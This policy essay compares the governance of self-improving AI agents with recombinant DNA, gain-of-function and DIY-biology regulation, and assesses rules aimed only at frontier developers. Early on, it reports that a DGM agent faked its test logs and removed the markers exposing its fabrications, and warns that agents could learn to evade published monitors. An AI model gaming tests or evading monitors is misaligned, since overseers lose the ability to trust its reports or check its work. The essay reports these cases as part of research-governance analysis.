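Outsiders learn how self-improving agents behave largely from published university work. Zhang and colleagues, for example, reported that a DGM agent faked its test logs. Because the method was published, Ren and colleagues could rerun it, and they found that its gains barely carried over to other benchmarks. If universities stopped publishing such work, safety researchers would have fewer systems to study, and regulators would depend more on what companies chose to tell them.

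Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge this drawback: openness gives outsiders some view of laboratories' projects, which they need to hold the laboratories accountable. In interviews by Field and colleagues, participants who expected companies to keep their models internal were also more likely to worry about oversight.

Researchers could withhold only some of their work. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers put extra work into defensive tools and publish those first, or share some results only with other scientists. A group with a dangerous self-improvement method could publish its failures, its safety precautions and a rough measure of the gain, but not the method itself. This would warn other researchers of the danger, but they couldn't check the claim unless the group let a few of them see the method. The announcement could also prompt rivals to look for the method.

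Researchers may also need to withhold some defensive methods. The Grover team found that when it used a detector to filter out the model's recognisable fake articles, the remaining ones were harder to detect. An agent that can read a published description of its monitor might learn to evade it, just as some DGM versions removed the markers that revealed their fabrications. A group could reasonably publish that its agents cheated but share the details of its detector only with researchers who need to test it.

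## What do recombinant DNA and DIY biology show?

Biologists have fifty years of experience with research that many people can do and some fear. In the United States they have paused their own experiments, accepted safety rules from their main funder and submitted to inspection by a city. Rules worked best on researchers who needed public money or physical materials, and self-improving agents need little of either.

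### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put this recombinant DNA into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. They mostly used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the biochemist Paul Berg was working with DNA from a tumour virus when a colleague, Robert Pollack, warned that it might get into *E. coli* and endanger laboratory workers. Berg couldn't rule this out, so he postponed the experiment.

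In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists asked colleagues around the world to show similar restraint. Their letter to *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, called for a voluntary halt to two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or toxin genes, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. The signatories conceded that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". The letter had no legal force and many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine reports that everyone observed the moratorium. Scientists probably complied partly because several signatories had pioneered the technique and were postponing their own work too.

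About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. They agreed that most work could resume if the containment matched the estimated risk (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*). Containment could be physical, such as safety cabinets and airlocks, or biological, using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The participants still wanted to defer the riskiest experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

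The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a physical containment level from P1 to P4 and a biological containment level from EK1 to EK3. At EK2, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the lab.

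The guidelines were a condition of funding, not a law. They originally bound only research supported by NIH, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress. Other federal agencies soon imposed them on their own grant holders, but privately funded researchers and companies remained free to ignore them.

Congress tried to close this gap and failed. Bills in 1977 and 1978 proposed measures ranging from a moratorium to licences for researchers and laboratories. Two major bills got through committee, but neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate. A milder bill in 1980 would only have required people not covered by the guidelines to notify the government of their work, but Congress didn't act on it either. Most companies still chose to follow the guidelines. They had good reason to while Congress was considering something stricter, though it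 is hard to know how much that threat influenced them.

### The city that made the rules binding

In February 1977, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, unanimously passed the *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology*. The ordinance covered all recombinant DNA experiments in the city, whoever paid for them. Congress had not passed such a law. The National Library of Medicine is therefore wrong to state that no local proposal became law.

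The ordinance made NIH's guidelines compulsory and added local rules. A city committee reviewed proposals and visited laboratories. Violators faced fines of $200 a day, roughly $1,000 in today's money, and the health commissioner could close the facility. The city banned the most hazardous class of experiments. Institutions also had to try to check whether the bacteria had got into their workers' intestines.

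The Cambridge council extended its rules in 1981, mainly to cover private manufacturers, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*. The extension required annual inspections of large-scale facilities. Officials at Biogen, a biotechnology company that was planning to move to the city, said they would be happy to follow NIH's guidelines. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, so strict local rules evidently didn't drive companies away.

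A later version, the Cambridge Public Health Department's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022), defines a "person" to include individuals as well as institutions and companies, so it would cover someone with a laboratory in a garage, though the city could enforce it only if it knew about the laboratory. The ordinance also keeps NIH's guidelines in force locally if NIH abolishes them.

### Relaxing the rules

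Researchers soon concluded that they had overestimated the danger. In 1978 NIH added a procedure for revising the guidelines, and in 1980 it lowered many containment requirements. In 1981 it exempted research with *E. coli* K-12, the weakened laboratory strain that about 80% of studies used. Some biologists wanted to make the guidelines entirely voluntary, but in 1982 NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

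The guidelines also left universities with permanent biosafety committees. In August 2026, NIH published a draft policy to replace the guidelines. Under NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), each committee would need at least five members, including two from outside the institution. It could approve a project for up to three years, but researchers would have to go back to the committee if they planned a change that might affect the original safety assessment.

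The draft covers all biomedical laboratory research involving biohazards at any institution that receives NIH money, even if someone else pays for the project. Compliance would be voluntary for everyone else.

### What Asilomar left out

Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* notes that people often cite Asilomar as a model for governing new technology, including AI. Historians and other scholars are more critical. In *Taking responsibility*, written for the meeting's fiftieth anniversary, Hurlbut (2025) calls Asilomar's reputation "near-mythic" and argues that its real legacy is an approach in which scientists govern themselves.

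Scientists had an interest in the result. Five of them organised the meeting, and although lawyers and journalists attended, the general public was not represented. Senator Edward Kennedy objected in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. Alexander Capron, a lawyer who attended, recalled in an interview with Michigan Public (2025) that participants "were mostly worked up about how exciting it will be to do the work". Money was also at stake. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and one of the technique's inventors co-founded the company Genentech in 1976.

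The agenda was also narrow. The summary statement covers accidental biological hazards but not weapons, patents or the alteration of human genes. In 1982, NIH's advisory committee decided not to prohibit the use of recombinant DNA for biological weapons, because an international convention already banned their development. The Soviet Union had signed that convention but was secretly running an enormous biological weapons programme.

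Berg later replied that the organisers had left aside wider ethical questions because they had little time and the safety problem was urgent. Defenders can also point out that the guidelines let useful research continue and helped to calm the public, and that the worst fears did not come true. In *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, his report on the anniversary meeting, Cobb (2025) writes that anyone who uses insulin should be grateful for genetic engineering and for Asilomar.

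The defence is convincing for laboratory accidents but not for the questions the meeting avoided. If only AI researchers met to discuss self-improving agents, they might produce good rules for sandboxes without ever asking whether anyone should automate AI research so quickly.

### Pauses on dangerous pathogens

In 2011, two teams of virologists, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. After a public outcry, about 40 flu researchers, including both team leaders, announced in January 2012 that they would stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. Few laboratories could safely do this work, so a small group could speak for most of the field. The same group decided when the pause would end, although it asked researchers in countries that had not yet settled their rules to wait.

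The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who campaigns against such research, complains that nobody compared its risks with its benefits beforehand. In *The Fauci factor* (2026), he objects that the heads of NIH publicly defended the experiments before the papers appeared.

The US government imposed a stronger pause in October 2014. It stopped new federal funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It also asked privately funded researchers to pause such experiments voluntarily. NIH later exempted some of the affected projects. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government adopted a procedure for reviewing such proposals.

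President Trump ordered another suspension in May 2025. The order also called for a permanent policy, but in September Reason (2025) reported that the White House had missed its deadlines. The policy, released in July 2026, bans federal funding for seven categories of "dangerous gain-of-function research", such as making a pathogen spread more easily. An institution that violates it can lose its eligibility for federal life-science funding for up to five years, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026).

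The ban only stops federal funding for the experiments. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), no general federal law regulates laboratory biosafety. A programme with legal penalties covers the possession, use and transfer of listed pathogens and toxins, but federal rules otherwise mostly don't cover privately funded research. Trump's order also asked for a strategy on privately funded research, though a report on the Chinese site Huxiu (2026) notes that the government would need Congress to regulate it.

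The new policy also replaces a system based mainly on lists with one based on what an experiment might produce. This covers pathogens too new to be listed, but it makes the rule harder to apply. According to Huxiu, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who supports stricter regulation, fears that the policy could be too loose or too strict. The 40 projects paused in 2025 remained paused, and about half of them concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. From the start, regulators of self-improving agents would have the same difficulty applying their rules, because they have no list of dangerous code.

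Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, reads the policy as generally allowing purely computational biology. The rules apply once that work produces a dangerous biological agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a government group will monitor the combination of AI and biology. The step from a computer design to a living organism gives biologists a natural point at which to intervene, but a self-improving AI agent never has to take such a step.

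### Biology at home

Do-it-yourself biologists work in garages, kitchens and shared community laboratories, usually without research grants. In 2011, amateur groups in Europe and North America wrote codes of ethics that called for safety, openness and peaceful purposes. A community laboratory can make its members follow a code and refuse entry to those who don't, but the people it turns away can still practice biology at home.

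The FBI tried to build trust with the amateurs. Its agents attended their events, held workshops and encouraged them to report suspicious behaviour. This way of getting information about a scattered community took few resources, and it depended on people being willing to talk. No known biological attack has come from an amateur laboratory, but few amateurs could have carried one out, so this is weak evidence that the codes or the FBI's efforts worked.

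California regulated the sellers instead. After publicity about biohackers who injected themselves with home-made treatments, the state passed a law in 2019 that requires companies selling gene-therapy kits to warn buyers, on their websites and on the packages, not to use the kits on themselves, though buyers can still ignore the warning.

The most ambitious control on supply is the screening of synthetic DNA. A customer sends a company a sequence as a text file, and before making the molecule, the company can check the customer's identity and compare the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. Companies in an industry group founded in 2009 have promised to do both. The group claims that its members have about 80% of the world's capacity, which would leave about a fifth outside the agreement.

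A 2024 federal framework used grant money to extend screening by requiring federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen. It put no direct duty on companies that sold only to private customers. According to Mondaq's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, Trump's May 2025 order called for a revised framework with enforcement provisions within 90 days. The screening standard was due to change on 13 October 2026, from flagging sequences that resemble listed ones to flagging those with a dangerous function. Less than two weeks before that date, Ram's *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (2026) reported that the government had not issued the guidance it had promised.

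The table shows who had to comply with each measure.

| Measure | Lever | Who was bound | Who was not | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium letter, 1974 | Appeal by leading scientists | Nobody formally | Everyone | Universal compliance until Asilomar |
| NIH Guidelines, 1976 | Research grants | NIH-funded researchers, then other federal grant holders | Companies and privately funded researchers | Most companies complied voluntarily |
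| Cambridge ordinance, 1977 | Local law and inspection | Everyone doing such research in the city | Laboratories elsewhere | Local oversight; the industry still grew |
| H5N1 pause, 2012 | Agreement among researchers | The signatories, morally | Other laboratories | Lasted about a year |
| Funding pause, 2014 to 2017 | Federal money | Federally funded projects | Private and foreign-funded work | Replaced by case-by-case review |
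| Federal policy since 2025 | Federal money | Federally funded research and institutions | Most private research | 40 projects paused; funding ban in July 2026 |
| DIY codes and FBI outreach | Persuasion | Nobody formally | Anyone who ignored them | Contacts and shared norms; effect on safety unknown |
| California kit law, 2019 | Labelling | Sellers | Buyers | Warnings, but no control over use |
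| DNA-order screening | Supply of materials | Participating companies and, under the 2024 framework, federally funded buyers | Other companies and their private customers | Broad but incomplete coverage |

### What carries over to self-improving agents

NIH could influence nearly the whole field in 1976 because it paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects. No funder has that power over self-improving agents, because experiments on them are cheap. But NIH's 2026 draft suggests a way to cover cheap experiments at universities. If the US National Science Foundation made a similar rule a condition of all its grants, a university would have to supervise every self-improvement experiment it hosted, even one that a doctoral student paid for. Few research universities could afford to lose those grants by refusing.

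Like DNA suppliers, commercial model providers and cloud companies can check a customer and refuse an order. But a DNA supplier sees the exact sequence it is about to make, while a cloud company sees only that its chips are in use. A biologist also has to place an order for each new sequence, unless the laboratory owns a DNA synthesizer. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights never has to order them again and can copy them for others, as people did with encryption software.

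The recombinant DNA pioneers were few enough to fit in one conference centre, and a researcher who broke the moratorium risked losing the respect of people who reviewed papers and grant proposals. The academic part of the self-improvement field is perhaps still small enough for the same approach to work. ICLR's 2026 workshop accepted 110 papers, so a meeting the size of Asilomar could include someone from nearly every team and agree on sandboxes and on which experiments to defer. But a recombinant DNA experiment required years of training, while an amateur can download a finished scaffold and run it the same day. For amateurs, the DIY biology codes, which depend entirely on goodwill, are a more realistic precedent than the moratorium.

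Local inspection worked in Cambridge because the laboratories had fixed locations, special equipment and staff who could report violations. A city or university could inspect a server room in the same way, and the Mendel Gödel Machine's eight chips would be easy enough to find. But a graphics card in a bedroom needs no safety cabinet or special ventilation, so an inspector would have no reason to visit. Biogen would have had to move a factory to avoid local rules, while an AI group could rent chips elsewhere within minutes.

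Berg stopped because he thought he and his staff might be in danger. Developers of self-improving agents have a similar reason to worry, since they could have files deleted or passwords stolen, and Zhang and colleagues used sandboxes although no one required them to. But many academics don't believe in an intelligence explosion, so a moratorium based on fear of one would probably get far less support than the 1974 moratorium did. Rules to prevent harm to researchers' own computers would be easier to agree on and would also contain some of the more serious accidents.

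Biologists could relax their rules safely because they had time to study the risks and because their standard bacterium, *E. coli* K-12, hardly changed between 1976 and 1981. But a scaffold that is harmless with today's AI model may be dangerous with next year's, even if its code stays the same. Any exemption for scaffold experiments should therefore cover only models up to a tested level of capability, and researchers who switch to a stronger model should need a new assessment.

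## How much do rules for frontier developers alone achieve?

Most laws and proposals on frontier AI bind a handful of large companies. The case against relying on them goes roughly like this:

1. The rules bind only a few companies.
2. Methods and models spread from those companies to people outside the rules, or other people work them out for themselves.
3. The restricted capability therefore appears elsewhere, perhaps a little later and with less oversight.
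4. It is about as dangerous there as it would have been at a frontier company, and the delay is worth little.

If all this is true, rules for frontier developers alone mostly change who builds a dangerous system first. Some defenders of these rules reply that the worst dangers arise at the largest companies. Others reply that a delay gives society time to prepare. MIRI, the nonprofit that wrote the draft treaty on superintelligence, accepts that methods spread and concludes that the rules should apply to everyone.

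### The case for regulating the largest companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that a capability can be more dangerous in some systems than in others. The most advanced systems may pose different kinds of risk, such as sophisticated deception during training, and other risks may be more severe because these systems are more capable. Someone has to investigate these risks at the companies where they first arise.

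One proposal would regulate a company as a whole, not its individual models. In its example, the rules cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. By its count, five to ten American companies are at the frontier.

Regulating the company suits self-improvement better than a compute threshold does. A company could use a very large model to discover a more efficient architecture, then train the successor with too little compute to meet the threshold. The successor would then escape the rule unless the law somehow traced it back to the larger model. A rule for the company would cover the successor, along with the company's security and its handling of secret algorithms.

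All this is a good reason to regulate the largest companies, but it doesn't show that regulating them is enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate if models well behind the frontier become highly dangerous. They write that they "do not have any very good answer" to how those models should be regulated. Strict limits on using and possessing them would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international coordination.

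The approach also depends on progress requiring scale. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that while capability came mainly from larger training runs, frontier development was relatively centralised and predictable because regulators could track the chips and energy it used. If cheap methods drive more of the progress, a company's size will be a less reliable guide to how dangerous its systems are.

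Rules that produce information are less vulnerable to the objection. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Ball observes that nobody proactively checks whether companies follow the safety plans that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require. He wants independent audits, like financial audits. These would be useful even if every method later spread, because they could give governments advance warning.

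### How quickly followers could catch up

Suppose the leading companies' best model scores 100 on a capability index and their followers' best model scores 95. Both sides gain 15 points a year, so the followers are four months behind. Rules then halve the leaders' pace to 7.5 points a year. If the followers keep their pace, they catch up in eight months (5 ÷ 7.5 = 0.67 years), when both sides score 105.

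In this case the rules don't delay the followers, who reach a score of 110 after a year with or without them. Without the rules, the leaders would have reached 110 after eight months, so the rules delay the date when anyone first reaches it by only four months, the followers' original lag. Stopping the leaders completely would not delay that date any further.

If a share d of the followers' progress depends on the leaders' outputs and methods, the followers' pace falls to 15(1 − d) + 7.5d points a year.

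| Case | Followers' yearly gain | Gap closes after | Leaders reach 110 after | Followers reach 110 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 15 points | Never | 8 months | 12 months |
| Rules, followers independent | 15 points | 8 months | 16 months | 12 months |
| Rules, half of followers' progress depends on leaders | 11.25 points | 16 months | 16 months | 16 months |
| Rules, all of it depends on leaders | 7.5 points | Never | 16 months | 24 months |

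These numbers are only an illustration. They assume a gap of 5 points, but Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models is 8 points, which would take about 13 months to close. The leaders might also learn from the followers once they had fallen behind. The followers are well-funded laboratories that the rules don't cover, perhaps because they are in another country. University groups and hobbyists don't train models near the frontier, but they can use whatever those laboratories release.

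Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) apply the same reasoning to countries in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they think the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

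### Do followers depend on the leaders?

There is some evidence that AI companies quickly adopt methods that work for their rivals. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before it answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that practically all the other frontier companies, including Google and DeepSeek, then replicated the approach. DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1. But these companies might have found the approach without o1, and some may already have been trying.

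Developers behind the frontier may also train their models on the leaders' outputs, though outsiders can't check how much this distillation contributes. Academics who build self-improving agents need a model that someone else trained, but they can use one from DeepSeek or Alibaba. American rules would therefore slow this research only if the rules also slowed Chinese developers.

The best evidence that university laboratories could in principle develop new methods without help from frontier companies is the small size of many experiments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. A good university laboratory has that much computing power.

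However, someone still has to find out which ideas work in large models. Scher also cites research showing that the benefits of several of the most important innovations depend on scale. A leader that tests a hundred ideas on a large cluster and publishes a model built on five of them saves its followers many failed experiments, if they can work out which five it used.

Catching up may also be much easier than leading. In December 2025, MIRI published an analysis suggesting that the compute needed to match an existing capability might fall by a factor of up to 60 a year, compared with the usual estimate of about three. That would be consistent with followers benefiting from the leaders' work, but it doesn't show how fast they could progress without it.

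Partial dependence therefore seems most likely. Nobody has measured it well enough to choose a row of the table.

### What a delay is worth

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner agrees that capabilities spread but argues that a delay still has value. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During that time, governments could help power companies improve their security, stockpile protective equipment or expand screening of DNA orders.

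Toner distinguishes policies that target the frontier from those that target a fixed level of capability. The best model costs more to train every year, so a government regulating the frontier can watch a few enormous computing clusters. But any given model gets cheaper to match, so a government that wanted to keep a certain hacking ability from everyone indefinitely would have to watch more and more people. She compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion because of the traces in the soil.

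In the lag example, slowing the leaders can shorten society's buffer, which is the time between the leaders reaching 110 and the followers reaching it. Without rules, the buffer is four months. With rules, it disappears if the followers progress independently, because they reach 110 first, but it doubles to eight months if they depend entirely on the leaders.

A rule that delayed only a model's release would keep the early warning, because the company could still build the model and tell the government what it can do. Toner supports limited delays of this kind. But these delays would not prevent accidents inside the company or stop it from using the model to build a successor.

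Self-improvement adds another problem because, as Toner acknowledges, a new technique could suddenly make already widespread models much better at hacking. A better scaffold is that kind of technique, and people can apply it to downloaded models the day they read about it. She also says her argument doesn't cover losing control of AI systems smarter than people, because society has no experience of adapting to that.

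The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are even more skeptical of restrictions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argue that restrictions can delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by a few months at most, and that a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could undo the restrictions. They would rather build resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source.

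Kapoor and Narayanan's best example is software that finds security flaws automatically. Such tools have outperformed people for years and anyone can download them, yet they came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have better access to the systems they test. Kapoor and Narayanan want similar testing for hospitals, schools and power grids. They admit that the transition won't be smooth, that restricting access might help in the short run, and that the American government is bad at this kind of long, coordinated work.

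Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and blocks good uses along with bad ones. Scher and colleagues reply that some future weapons may be too hard to defend against. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have time to do terrible damage first.

Resilience is clearly worth funding, since it helps against frontier companies' mistakes as well as hobbyists'. But strong security at a hospital, which protects it against hackers, doesn't protect it against AI research that moves too quickly for anyone to supervise. The case for resilience is therefore much stronger for misuse than for recursive self-improvement itself.

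### Restricting only the company in the lead

Jeremy Howard's proposal would bind even fewer companies than current laws do. In June, just after Anthropic announced its hidden limits on AI research with Claude Fable 5, he suggested that the laboratory with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else should have access to it (posts reproduced in Willison, 2026). He wrote that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance, and that no laboratory would gain a dangerous amount of power.

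The first claim is wrong because the second-best laboratory could use the top model to build a better one, which would advance the frontier. That laboratory would then have to stop using its new model, but a third could do the same. In the lag example, if the leaders slowed to 7.5 points a year and access to their model sped the followers up to 20 points a year, the gap would close in less than five months.

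The leader could also carry on with its second-best model or keep its best model out of the rankings. The first option also makes Amodei's waiting period less effective.

Howard's second claim is more plausible, because a leader that can't use its own best model will find it harder to extend its lead. He wants to spread self-improvement as widely as possible rather than slow it down, and he argues that a company that calls for a slowdown while holding the best model should restrict itself first. That is a fair challenge to Anthropic, but as a safety rule it would give the strongest research tools to many organisations with less oversight than the leader.

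### When sharing speeds up the whole field

Even if every company's self-improvement is under control, the field as a whole might not be. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models whether a small improvement in AI's research ability leads to a larger or a smaller one in the next development cycle. For a single organisation, the answer depends on the ratio

R = χa/σ

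Here, a measures how strongly a gain in capability raises the productivity of later research if nothing gets in the way. The share of that effect that survives testing, training and deployment is χ, which lies between 0 and 1, and σ measures how quickly further progress becomes harder as capability rises. Improvements grow from cycle to cycle if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. With a = 3, χ = 0.5 and σ = 2, R is 0.75. If the organisation gets better at using the AI's ideas and χ rises to 0.8, R becomes 1.2.

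In Burtsev's basic model, extra money or chips speed up progress without changing R. A cap on spending would therefore slow a company but wouldn't stop its improvements from compounding. A waiting period would lengthen each cycle, which would also slow the compounding without ending it.

When there are several organisations, each also benefits from the others' improvements. Burtsev puts all these effects into a matrix with one row and one column per organisation. The field's ratio is the matrix's spectral radius, roughly the factor by which a small improvement grows per cycle once it has spread through the field.

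In a hypothetical field of three identical laboratories, an improvement of 1 unit at any one of them leads to 0.6 units at the same laboratory in the next cycle and 0.25 units at each of the other two. If the laboratories were isolated, the improvement would shrink from 1 to 0.6 and then to 0.36. With sharing, the total across all three grows from 1 to 1.1 and then to 1.21, so the field is self-amplifying although no single laboratory is.

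Suppose a rule halves one laboratory's own ratio, from 0.6 to 0.3, but leaves the sharing unchanged. The field's ratio falls only to about 1.02, so improvements still compound. If that laboratory instead stopped exchanging anything with the others, the remaining two would have a ratio of 0.85 and their improvements would fade. A rule for one laboratory may achieve a lot or very little, depending on how much the others get from that laboratory.

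Burtsev also simulates three imaginary research environments. An open environment with strong sharing goes from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for competing closed laboratories, even though its research effort is a fifth lower. But he chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, and nobody has measured how strongly improvements at one organisation speed up research at another.

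His model also reduces each organisation's capability to a single number. Its threshold for the whole field applies to small improvements and doesn't account for delays. Progress gets harder as capability approaches a limit, so the amplification eventually stops unless a new discovery moves the limit. The result shows that a regulator can't prove the field safe by checking each company separately, but not that university groups and hobbyists contribute enough to make a difference.

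### Banning the research as well

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would restrict AI research as well as computing power, but would allow narrow uses of AI such as medical diagnosis. They say that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but they think limits on computing power alone would soon fail.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares the treaty's limit for unmonitored clusters, 16 H100s, to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the limit would have to fall by two-thirds annually to maintain the same protection. It would be about five H100s after one year and a fifth of an H100 after four, which ordinary home computers can match. A sudden advance could require a faster reduction. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer architecture alone cut the necessary computation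 by a factor of 7.2.

This is a convincing argument that no limit on chips can last if research continues freely. But enforcement is difficult. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world. He lists 28 measures that might help, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and search warrants. Some academics might even reveal their own violations by publishing forbidden results out of conviction.

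A research ban could work without catching everyone. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls this figure speculative. If efficiency gains slowed in proportion, then with 10% of the research remaining, the monitoring limit would take about 40 years to fall to the level of home computers instead of four. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because the first researchers to leave a field aren't always the most productive, and a few talented people could still find a major shortcut.

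Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist. A government would also need to be very confident about the danger before it imprisoned people for machine-learning research.

### Exempting small actors, or including them

Critics can call a rule for frontier companies unsafe if it exempts small actors, or say that it protects the large companies from competition if it includes them.

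The objection that exemptions are unsafe is partly right, because small groups can develop important methods on a few chips and make last year's models more dangerous. But they depend on models that others have trained, and laws against hacking already apply to them. The risk from an exemption therefore depends on the strongest model that exempt people can get.

The objection that these rules hurt competition is mostly about fixed costs. If a compulsory safety review cost $500,000 a year, it would take 0.005% of a $10 billion research budget but a quarter of a start-up's $2 million budget. Ball and Ramakrishnan set their spending threshold high partly to avoid pushing the market towards a few large firms.

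Who writes the rules also matters. According to Lawfare, the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. Critics fear that the industry would capture it. If the organisation could also regulate start-ups and universities, the largest companies might help decide what their future competitors are allowed to research.

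Scher and colleagues respond to a related worry, that their treaty would help authoritarian governments. They argue that doing nothing is more dangerous, because superintelligence could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology. This argument works only for readers who think superintelligence is a realistic prospect, and it doesn't justify requiring the same paperwork from a doctoral student as from OpenAI.

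The two charges are easier to reconcile for some duties than for others. If a developer has to test a powerful model before publishing its weights, the developer pays for the test, which protects against everyone who might have downloaded a dangerous model. Requiring a licence for every self-improvement experiment would place most of the burden on students and start-ups, while people who ignore the law could run the same experiments at home.
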